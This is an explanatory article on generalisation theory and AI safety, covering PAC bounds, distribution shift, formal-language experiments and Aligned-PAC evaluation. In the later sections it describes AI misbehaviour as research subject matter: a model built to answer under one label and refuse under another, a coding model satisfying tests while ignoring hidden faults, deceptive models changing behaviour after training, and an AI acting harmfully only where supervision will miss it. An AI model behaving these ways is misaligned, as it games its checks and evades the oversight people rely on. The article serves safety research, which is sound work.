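# Reliable generalisation and AI safety: open problems and formal models of computation

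## Generalisation, distribution shift and formal languages

In machine learning (ML), generalisation is the behaviour of a trained system on inputs outside its training data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) began *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, by writing that reliable generalisation "lies at the heart of safe ML and AI" and that understanding when and how neural networks generalise "remains one of the most important unsolved problems in the field".

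The statement about safety is that developers train a system on one set of inputs and people then use it on others, so anyone who calls the system safe is predicting how it will behave on inputs that nobody has yet tried. The statement about understanding is that researchers cannot make such predictions well. Given a network and its training data, they could not say in advance on which new inputs it would keep behaving as it had in training. Delétang and colleagues assert the link to safety without arguing for it, and their experiments concern the problem of understanding.

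### Training data, test data and the one-source assumption

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples, the training data, closer to the desired outputs. A network can do well on the training data by memorising it, so researchers check whether it has learned anything more by counting its errors on test data, which are examples kept out of training.

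Test errors indicate how a model will perform in later use only if the later inputs resemble the test data. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment of generalisation, assumes that all examples in training, testing and use are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. Test inputs from the training distribution are called in distribution, and those from any other distribution are called out of distribution.

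Under the one-source assumption it is possible to prove that a learner will generalise. The simplest guarantee concerns a learner that chooses from a finite list H of candidate rules, or hypotheses, one of which is exactly right. The learner always returns a rule that makes no mistake on its N training examples. Fix an error rate ε that would be tolerable, and a probability δ of drawing an unlucky training set. If

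N ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of rules on the list and ln the natural logarithm, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the source.

Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove this in a few lines in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes. A rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a single random example wrong with probability greater than ε, so it gets that example right with probability at most 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it gets all N right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no more than e^(−εN). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them gets every example right is at most |H|e^(−εN). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for N gives the formula. The proof must sum over all the bad rules because the learner picks its rule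 after seeing the examples. Schapire and Mittal also show a shorter proof that treats the chosen rule as if it were fixed beforehand, and they explain why that proof is wrong.

If |H| = 2^20, a little over a million rules, which is the number that twenty yes-or-no choices can specify, and ε and δ are both 0.01, then ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Dividing their sum, 18.47, by ε gives 1,847 examples. As a check, a rule with an error rate of exactly one per cent fits all 1,847 examples with probability 0.99^1847, about nine in a billion. The chance that at least one of a million such rules does so is roughly 0.009, just under δ. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so 3,234 are enough for 2^40 rules, about a trillion.

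### When the source changes

The guarantee holds for any source, but it relies on the training and test distributions being the same, as Cuzzolin (2024) points out in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*. A distribution shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

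Every rule on the list now has two error rates, one by day and one by night. The rules to worry about are those that err at night, but all the training examples come from the day. Consider a rule that makes no errors on daytime images but misclassifies forty per cent of night-time ones. The proof relied on a bad rule having at most a 1 − ε chance of classifying each training example correctly. That step fails here because this rule has probability 1 of classifying all N daytime examples correctly. The examples are still independent and the probabilities can still be added, but the sum now contains a term that does not shrink as N grows.

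Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the situation as an equation. Let P be the training source, Q the source in use, and R the average error of a trained predictor f. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ_{P→Q}(f),

where Δ is the price of changing sources. Classical theory bounds the gap between the error on the training examples and R_P, and it leaves Δ alone. Zhao lists several ways for Δ to be large. The new inputs may lie in a region that the training source never covered. The correct answers may follow a different rule, as when a legislature changes the law and an old answer to a legal question becomes wrong; the usual name for this is concept shift. In covariate shift, by contrast, the inputs change while the rule linking input to answer stays put, as with the camera at night.

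The network may instead have learned a shortcut. Zhao's toy model has a stable feature, which determines the correct label everywhere, and an unstable one, which matches the label with a probability that varies from place to place. If the unstable feature always matches in training, a network that follows it makes no errors there, just like a network that follows the stable feature. If the match then falls to one case in ten after deployment, the network that follows the unstable feature is wrong nine times in ten.

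Training data alone cannot guarantee that a learner will succeed under distribution shift. The learner also needs some assumption that connects P and Q. Zhao gives a short proof for the case in which Q puts some weight on a region where P puts none. Zhao considers two problems whose correct answers agree outside the region and are opposite inside it. The training data are the same for both problems, so the learner returns the same rule for both, and that rule must be wrong in the region for at least one of them.

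### Inductive bias

The same difficulty arises with a handful of numbers. Delétang and colleagues use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. Most people continue it with 10, having in mind the rule that the nth term is 2n. But the rule

2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

fits equally well for every value of c, because the added term is zero at the first four places. At the fifth place it comes to 10 + 24c, which is 34 if c is 1, 11 if c is 1/24, and any other number one likes for a suitable c. The sequence might also simply repeat and go back to 2. The four given terms do not favour any of these rules over the rest. Whoever answers 10 has brought a preference to the problem.

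Such a preference is called an inductive bias. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025), so it does not imply prejudice. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue from the No Free Lunch theorems that learners need an inductive bias.

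In the guarantee for finite lists, the inductive bias is the list itself, which excludes every other rule. Neural networks have looser preferences. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the term "soft" inductive bias for cases where the learner could represent almost any solution but favours some of them. According to Delétang and colleagues, these preferences come from the network's architecture, the training procedure and the random distribution from which the initial parameters are drawn. Nobody writes the preferences down as a list of favoured rules, so it is hard to predict which of the many rules that fit the training data a network will learn. Designing a learner with a stronger bias generally makes it suitable for fewer problems.

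### Formal languages and the Chomsky hierarchy

To find out which rule a network has learned, an experimenter needs tasks whose correct rule is known exactly. Formal languages suit this purpose much better than photographs, because nobody can write down the rule that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of wolves. A formal language is a precisely defined, usually infinite, set of strings over a finite alphabet. For example, the palindromes over the alphabet {0, 1} form a language that contains 0110 but not 0111.

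A grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules, and it can generate an infinite language. For example, one grammar generates the palindromes of 0s and 1s by starting from a symbol P and allowing P to become 0P0, 1P1, 0, 1 or nothing. One derivation is P → 0P0 → 01P10 → 01110. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into types by the rules they permit. Each type turned out to match a kind of automaton, an abstract machine with a specified form of memory that accepts or rejects strings. An automaton recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and no others. The resulting Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory needed to recognise them. The example languages below are from Delétang and colleagues.

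| Level | Automaton | Memory | Example language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state automaton | A fixed number of states | One or more 0s, then one or more 1s |
| Context-free | Push-down automaton | States and an unlimited stack | Palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | States and a tape whose length depends on the input | Any word written twice in a row |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | States and an unbounded tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

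The examples show why each kind of memory is needed. To check that a string consists of 0s followed by 1s, a machine has to remember only whether the 1s have begun. The first half of a palindrome can be any length, so no fixed number of states can store it. A stack can, and because the machine adds and removes symbols only at the top, they come back in reverse order, as the second half requires. When a word is written twice, the second half repeats the first in its original order, so a stack returns the symbols in the wrong order. A tape works because the machine can visit its cells in any order. In the halting example, the recognising machine simulates the machine described and accepts if the simulation stops. The simulation may take any amount of time and tape, and the recogniser runs forever if the simulation never stops.

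Each level contains the ones above it in the table, so every regular language is also context-free. The counter languages are a further class that overlaps several levels. Their automata have a fixed number of states and one or more counters with no upper limit, and they recognise all regular languages and some but not all context-sensitive ones. One counter language is the set of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s.

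Parity is the standard example of a very easy language. PARITY, as *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) defines it, contains the binary strings in which the number of 1s is even. A finite-state automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", recognises it. The machine starts in "even", changes state whenever it reads a 1, stays where it is when it reads a 0, and accepts if it finishes in "even". On the string 10110 it goes through these steps:

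| Symbol read | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | odd |
| 0 | odd | odd |
| 1 | odd | even |
| 1 | even | odd |
| 0 | odd | odd |

The automaton finishes in "odd" and correctly rejects 10110, which has three 1s. With one more 1 at the end, it would have moved back to "even" and accepted the string. Like this one, every finite-state automaton is defined by a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. A longer string takes more steps but no more memory, so the same two states are enough for strings of any length.

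Delétang and colleagues trained networks on transduction, which turns an input string into an output string, instead of yes-or-no recognition. They did so because a classifier must also learn from strings outside the language, and there is no general recipe for choosing a finite and sufficient set of these. The level of a transduction task depends on the mapping. Reversing a string of a's and b's needs a stack, even though the possible inputs and the possible outputs are both trivially regular sets. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) reports experiments that return to recognition, on the grounds that the theorems concern recognisers and that substitute tasks resemble recognition only informally.

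### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time. At each step, it uses the same function to update its hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. An RNN closely resembles a finite-state automaton, except that its hidden state can take continuous values, while an automaton has a finite set of states.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network (RNN) with a memory cell and learned gates that control what enters and leaves the cell. The cell can serve as a counter, so in theory LSTMs are more expressive than plain RNNs and can recognise counter languages.

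The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It processes all positions of a string in parallel, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the others. Attention alone does not account for order, so designers add a positional encoding, which marks each symbol's position in the string.

These descriptions alone do not establish where each architecture belongs on the Chomsky hierarchy in practice, so researchers have to test this. Mathematicians have proved that RNNs and transformers can match Turing machines, but Delétang and colleagues call those proofs impractical because they assume unlimited numerical precision and an unlimited number of steps. The proofs also concern expressivity, meaning what an architecture can compute with some setting of its parameters. Gradient descent cannot search every setting and may never find one that works.

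### Length as a test of generalisation

Experiments usually test length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. In an example from *The Imitation Game* (2025), a model learns addition from numbers of 10 to 30 digits and maintains its performance on numbers of 30 to 50 digits. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They found that the networks' success broadly followed the Chomsky hierarchy, with LSTMs and transformers as exceptions.

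Length is a convenient distribution shift to study because a formal language defines the correct answer for strings of every length. A short program can generate and label as many test strings as the experimenter wants, and the distance from the training data is a single number that can be increased gradually. Few other shifts allow this. When a medical model is used at a new hospital, somebody has to label the new cases, and it may be unclear how different the hospital is or whether the correct answers still follow the old rule.

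Memorising the examples does not help a network here, since none of the longer strings appeared in training. Rules that only resemble the right one also tend to fail quickly. For example, the rule "accept if the number of 1s among the first 40 symbols is even" agrees with PARITY on every string of up to 40 symbols, so the two cannot be distinguished by training at those lengths, just as the rule that failed at night could not be detected from daytime photographs. On random longer strings it is right half the time, and its chance of getting twenty in a row right is about one in a million. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calls length generalisation a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying language. Since such rules fit the training data equally well, a network that passes does so because its inductive bias happens to suit the task.

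Success far beyond the training range makes it probable, but does not prove, that the network has learned the rule. A network that followed PARITY for the first 500 symbols and ignored the rest would pass every test up to length 500. Training on 40 symbols would not lead a network to a cut-off at exactly 500, but limits beyond the tested lengths do exist. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), which uses the same training and test lengths, the theorem that extends a learned procedure to longer inputs covers lengths up to 2,310, the range of the machine's internal clocks. Accuracy can also fall gradually. Delétang and colleagues saw it drop slightly with length even on some tasks they counted as solved, which they attributed to small numerical errors that accumulate from step to step. They add that a claim about inputs of arbitrary length would require extracting the automaton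 from the network and analysing it.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned the wrong rule or its internal computation may break down at unfamiliar lengths. The second explanation could apply to transformers, since longer strings contain positions whose encodings never occurred in training. Delétang and colleagues suspected this cause when they found that the activations inside a transformer looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. A failed run also does not show that the architecture is incapable of the task, since a different training procedure might have found parameters that work.

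Results reported as length generalisation are also not all comparable. In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of arithmetic test that share the label. Most arithmetic studies keep the form of the sum and make its two numbers longer. Others, including Delétang and colleagues' work on modular arithmetic, add more numbers to the expression, so the network has to carry out more operations, with deeper dependencies between them.

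## The argument that safety depends on generalisation

Delétang and colleagues only asserted the link between generalisation and safety. Other researchers have argued for it at length, mostly in work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. Their versions differ in emphasis, but the argument they share runs roughly as follows:

1. Training and testing cover only a small part of the inputs that a system will meet in use.
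2. Many different functions agree on the inputs covered and differ on the rest.
3. Some of those differences would cause harm.
4. Therefore nobody can be assured that a system is safe without knowing which of these functions it has learned.

The argument begins with the limits of training data. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, training data determine a model's behaviour only on "the narrow slice of inputs they contain", and infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere.

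Training covers only a small fraction of the inputs a large model can receive. A small sample can be enough when all inputs come from one source, just as a poll of a thousand people can describe a nation, but the inputs covered in training differ in kind from the others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that developers finish training language models on curated collections of tasks, which inevitably differ from what users later ask for. Broader training would reduce this difference but not remove it. Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet situations that could not have arisen during its training.

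It is a mathematical fact that many functions agree on the covered inputs, as the number sequence and Zhao's proof illustrated. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example with photographs. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The rules "answer x" and "answer x ⊕ y", where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, agree on every training image. When the top-left pixel is yellow, the second rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. A network could represent either rule about equally easily.

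Aaronson and colleagues add that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way. Even if a bad function fits the data, training may never produce it, and mathematics alone cannot settle how often it does.

### A failure built on purpose

Barzdukas and colleagues constructed a case in which training picks a function that fails on other inputs. They gave a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, multiple-choice questions headed either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first trained it on 1,500 written answers from two invented characters, Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob, who does the reverse. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Next they applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to questions with label A only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On the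 same questions with label B, it fell from 0.40 to zero because the model now always answered as Alice.

The questions are the same, so the drop cannot be a loss of ability. Barzdukas and colleagues explain it by modelling the network as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, which are rules for responding to inputs. They prove that during training, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward approaches zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of their weights keeps growing in favour of the one that started with more weight. So when a safe policy and an unsafe one tie for the highest reward, the outcome depends on which had more weight before training.

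The researchers deliberately created the split between Alice and Bob, and they offer the result as an existence proof. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a split.

### Which differences cause harm

Whether a difference between functions is harmful depends on how they are used. Plaut collects cases in which such a difference did harm. Networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from others. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Face classifiers trained mostly on white faces performed poorly on other faces. These cases show that some failures of generalisation do real damage, but not how much damage a particular system could do, which depends on what its users allow it to control.

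Plaut argues that a system that behaved badly in training would presumably not have been released, so bad behaviour in use probably comes from some difference between training and use. This argument covers a large class of safety failures, but he lists exceptions. A failure may have occurred in training too rarely for anyone to notice, or the developers may have noticed it and judged it acceptable. Several agents that are each safe alone may do harm together. Privacy problems also seem to have little to do with distribution shift.

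### Is it necessary to know the function?

The conclusion that safety depends on generalisation is more contestable than the premises. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) defend a strong form of it in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. Tests alone therefore cannot assure the safety of a general-purpose system in wide use. Most current alignment methods work by changing the training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, the structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs, and researchers understand neither link well.

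Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe how training might go wrong even when the data single out the right behaviour. Their example comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks. Let v be the intended solution, which is accurate but complex, and let u be a simpler solution that fits slightly worse. Write ℓ for the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and λ for the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, a Bayesian learner with n examples prefers u as long as

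n / ln n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)).

If v's complexity is 10 higher and its loss is 0.01 lower, the right-hand side is 1,000, and the learner favours the wrong solution until it has about 9,100 examples.

The theorem is about Bayesian inference, but developers train models with gradient descent. As evidence that something similar happens in practice, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers approached a simpler solution during training before settling on a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised the data. So a preference for simplicity can help or hurt, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simple one.

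They answer two objections. The first is that trial and error has served machine learning well and will continue to do so. They reply that engineers also built steam engines without much theory, until higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary. The analogy makes it plausible that AI will need theory too, but does not prove it. The second objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. In reply, they point to the interpretable structure that researchers have already found inside language models, but concede that the understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach.

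A theorem by Aaronson and colleagues suggests that less knowledge might be enough. Suppose the correct rule f and the learned rule h each depend on at most k of the n features of an input. Given enough training examples (the number needed grows with k log n), any such h that fits them all will, with high probability, be wrong on at most a fraction ε of test inputs. The training and test distributions must match on the features that f or h uses, but they may differ in any way on the others. In the photograph example, a network that learned x is unaffected by any change in the pixel. A network that learned x ⊕ y uses the pixel, so the theorem gives no guarantee once the pixel's colour changes. An inspector who knew which features a network used could identify shifts under which it would stay accurate, without knowing the whole function.

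AISI puts the stress on predicting which function training will produce. Its open questions on generalisation and inductive bias include these:

- When does a network that appears aligned on its training distribution stop behaving that way in new situations, and how much of this is due to chance in the initial parameters?
- How likely are large language models to develop tendencies towards deception?
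- Which theory could have predicted known failures in advance? Most present explanations, AISI complains, are stories told afterwards about a "brittle shortcut".
- Do measures of complexity such as the local learning coefficient predict changes in a model's abilities or honesty?
- How fast does a model forget its safety constraints when developers go on training it, and can anyone prove an upper limit on that rate?
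- Is there a statistic that reveals an objective which a model is concealing, and does it rise predictably with scale?
- Can mathematicians find a preference for simple hypotheses that a computer can apply efficiently, so that guarantees cover real systems as well as idealised ones?

AISI knows of no earlier work on the last three.

### When the wrong thing generalises

Reliable generalisation is not enough to make a system safe. AISI writes that a perfectly robust and perfectly generalising policy is still dangerous if its objective contradicts human values. For example, a programming model rewarded only for passing a set of tests might learn to satisfy the tests without regard to hidden faults, and do the same in every new project. Its software would be unsafe even though the model generalised very well.

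A system's abilities can also generalise when its aims do not. Plaut describes an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun in levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies as skilfully as before. If reaching the wall were harmful, a clumsier agent that fell into the first gap would be safer. A system with the wrong aims can therefore become more dangerous when its abilities generalise better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report a worry that abilities usually survive a change of circumstances better than alignment does.

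The argument for safety thus needs the narrower claim that the wanted behaviour must generalise. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats alignment as a matter of propensities, meaning behavioural tendencies rather than abilities. In its account, good behaviour must both extend to new situations and persist when somebody adds a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a language model use tools and act as an agent. Researchers have discussed new situations widely but neglected scaffolds.

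A deceptive model might change its behaviour when it detects that training has ended, but *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) stresses that models can misgeneralise for many reasons other than deception, and that how they do so has repeatedly surprised researchers.

### Alignment as generalisation to new requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats the problem of the wrong objective as a case of generalisation. It describes the alignment problem as the gap between what developers want and the proxy (the measurable stand-in) that they use for training. For example, developers cannot write a formula for safe and comfortable driving, so they train the car to imitate human drivers.

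An average over ordinary driving can hide a serious fault. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a hazard, and a change to the model lowers its loss by 0.001 in ordinary situations but raises it by 1 in hazards. The average loss falls by about 0.0009, so the car has improved according to the proxy even though it handles hazards much worse.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their alternative Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the type of guarantee given earlier for finite lists, in which δ covers "probably" and ε covers "approximately". They replace the single average with a family of requirements, each of which is a triple (ℓ, D, τ):

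- ℓ is a loss function that scores the model's behaviour.
- D is a distribution of the situations in which the requirement matters.
- τ is a threshold, the highest average loss that is still acceptable.

One requirement might limit the imitation loss in ordinary traffic. Another might limit the collision rate in a set of situations that are all hazardous. Let T be a distribution over the whole family. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

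Pr_{(ℓ, D, τ) ∼ T} [ E_{x ∼ D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ],

which is the probability that h violates a requirement drawn at random from T. (E denotes an average, here over situations x drawn from D.) A model gains nothing by improving on a requirement that it already satisfies, so smoother driving on wide roads cannot compensate for collisions. Developers can also give hazards as much weight in T as they like, however rare hazards are on the road.

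The learner sees only some of the requirements, so whether it is aligned depends on whether its success on these extends to the others. An evaluator can test this by holding back some requirements, just as one holds back examples.

#### How much evaluation is enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work out how large the evaluation of a trained model must be. They scale losses and thresholds to between 0 and 1 and score each requirement by its squared violation, which is the square of the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it does not. A loss of 0.25 against a threshold of 0.05 scores 0.04. The misalignment gap is the average score over T minus the average score over the training requirements. A large gap means that the model violates the requirements in T more than its performance on the training requirements suggested.

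The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements from T, test the model on k fresh examples of each, and average the scores. The evaluator then does the same with N random draws from the training requirements and subtracts one average from the other. If

N = ⌈8 ln(4/δ) / ε²⌉ and k = ⌈1/ε⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, the estimate lies within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ.

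For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is ln 80, or 4.382. Multiplying by 8 and dividing by 0.01 gives 3,505.6, so the evaluator needs 3,506 fresh requirements. At 10 examples each, that is 35,060 examples, and the matching sample from the training requirements brings the total to 70,120.

The proof adds up two sources of error. With high probability, the average of 3,506 scores lies within 0.025 of its expected value. Using only k = 10 examples per requirement makes the measured loss noisy, and squaring turns the noise into an upward bias of at most 1/(4k), also 0.025. Each of the two averages is therefore off by at most 0.05, and their difference by at most 0.1.

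On this scale, 0.1 is a loose tolerance. A model could satisfy all its training requirements, with an estimated gap of zero, and still have a true average score over T of 0.1, which is what it would get if it missed every threshold by about 0.32. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 70 million examples, because the total grows as 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient estimator whose total grows as 1/ε², and prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

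Another test comes closer to the original aim of few violations. The evaluator draws new requirements and accepts the model only if it passes every one. If a violation is counted only when the loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1, the paper's formula gives a test size of 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in all. A model that violates more than a tenth of the family of requirements then has at most a five per cent chance of passing. A good model may fail by bad luck, particularly if its loss on some requirement is close to the threshold.

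#### What the guarantee assumes

These results do not depend on how the model works inside or on the class of functions it came from. This weakens the conclusion that assurance requires knowing the learned function. An evaluator who can sample the right requirements can bound the rate of violations while treating the model as a black box.

Sampling the requirements is the hard part, because the results hold for the chosen T, and T has to represent what people want. A thousand requirements that nearly duplicate one another may leave out an important one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. Aligned-PAC extends the one-source assumption to requirements, so its results don't cover a kind of situation that nobody thought to include, just as the daytime training set didn't cover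 night-time.

The model must also be finalised before the evaluation. A developer who revises it in response to the results needs new requirements or a more careful analysis.

Alignment has become a problem of generalisation, but researchers still lack a theory of when that generalisation succeeds. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many training requirements a learner needs before it succeeds on unseen ones. Their training method, proxy-boosting, concerns only the requirements already seen. It trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements on which that model does badly, trains another, and repeats. In use, it picks one of these models at random. The proof assumes that some single model could meet every requirement with room to spare, and that each round of training beats the weighted thresholds by a margin ρ. With 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05,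 the theorem gives 24,355 rounds as sufficient, and each round trains a new model.

### Average-case and worst-case reliability

All these guarantees tolerate a small rate of failure, which can mean many failures over enough requests. An evaluator who tries 10,000 random requests and sees no failure can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests fail. Over a billion requests, there could still be up to about 300,000 failures.

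Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability found grows predictably with the number of queries. They extend this trend to forecast unwanted behaviour at up to a thousand times the number of queries they tested.

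Whether a given failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. The essay *low stakes alignment* considers the case in which no single decision matters much. Developers can then keep retraining the system on new data. It may behave badly for a while after each change in its inputs, but the total harm stays small, so distribution shift is not a serious worry.

However, retraining does not prevent the next failure. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Such failures are a recurring nuisance when the stakes are low, but if one mistake in 2027 could be disastrous, retraining after it would be too late.

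*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) uses a different objective for errors that nobody can repair. The objective is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, multiplied over all steps. An agent with a 0.999 chance at every step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 5,000. The average of the same chances would stay at 0.999 however long the agent ran.

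Failures may also be concentrated where they do the most damage. An error rate measured on random inputs is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker searches for inputs that fail. The system itself might also cause this pattern. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* considers an AI that acts harmfully only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably miss it. If those cases make up one request in a million, a benchmark of a few thousand questions will almost certainly contain none of them.

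The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that searching directly for the bad inputs is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. AISI therefore wants methods that estimate the probability of a behaviour too rare to turn up in random sampling. It also asks whether developers can limit what a system can do in the fraction ε of cases that a guarantee does not cover. AISI gives the example of debate, a proposed training method. Researchers hope to prove that a system trained this way is honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, but such a proof would not rule out a single very harmful lie in the remaining cases.

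Aligned-PAC has the same limit. A model certified to violate at most a tenth of its requirements may still violate the most important one. Each requirement only bounds an average, so a model can satisfy it and still take a single disastrous action.

### Asking for help or stopping

A system that could recognise unfamiliar situations might not need to generalise correctly to them. Plaut considers distribution shift and misgeneralisation inevitable, and proposes that agents should recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and then ask a person for help or fall back on a safe action. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase in the way. The training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so even a perfect learner could not determine which is correct from those data alone. The robot needs new information, which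 a person can supply.

Developers would not need to know which function a network has learned if they could tell when an input lies outside the range where they trust the network. But the mechanism that detects these inputs must also generalise, because it has to work on unfamiliar inputs.

Experiments by Plaut and his collaborators with the CoinRun agent show that this is a practical difficulty. They let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level and measured its score against how often it asked for help. Several established methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects this is because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step. It works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably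 missed the coin, and because going to the wall first does no harm in this game. In a setting where pursuing the wrong goal is dangerous, the request would come too late.

Language models give somewhat better results. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped to predict whether the answer was right, even in chat models, whose probabilities are badly calibrated. In another study, they told 12 models acting as agents in 144 simulated tasks to quit in specified kinds of risky situation. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. They did not compare this with a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may come from the reminder about safety.

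An agent with bad aims could also decline to ask. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but he intends the method for use in training, so that the agent remains uncertain about its objective and has a reason to ask, rather than for catching such agents after release. Supervision is also limited because people respond slowly and may have to supervise many systems. AISI raises another problem with stopping. If a system skips difficult inputs during training, developers lose its responses to the cases from which they could have learned most.

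Some theorems support caution. Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even where some mistakes are irreparable. Their proof assumes local generalisation. If the mentor said that an action is safe for one input, they write, it is "probably also safe" for similar inputs. The proof also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A related theorem for an agent with no mentor assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, and that the agent can measure how unfamiliar each situation is.

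Assumptions of this kind provide the connection between training and use that Zhao proved necessary, but they can fail. Plaut gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, an agent that judged similarity by size would treat the larger spot as familiar and would not ask for help. A better measure of similarity would separate the two spots, but Plaut leaves open whether existing detection methods in effect use one.

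## No Free Lunch theorems and Solomonoff induction

The No Free Lunch theorems give the most general reason why learners need such assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version by counting.

Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its values at m of them. The other n − m inputs could have any values, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of these functions have that value there, whichever value is chosen. The learner's answer at that input is therefore right for only one in k of the functions that fit.

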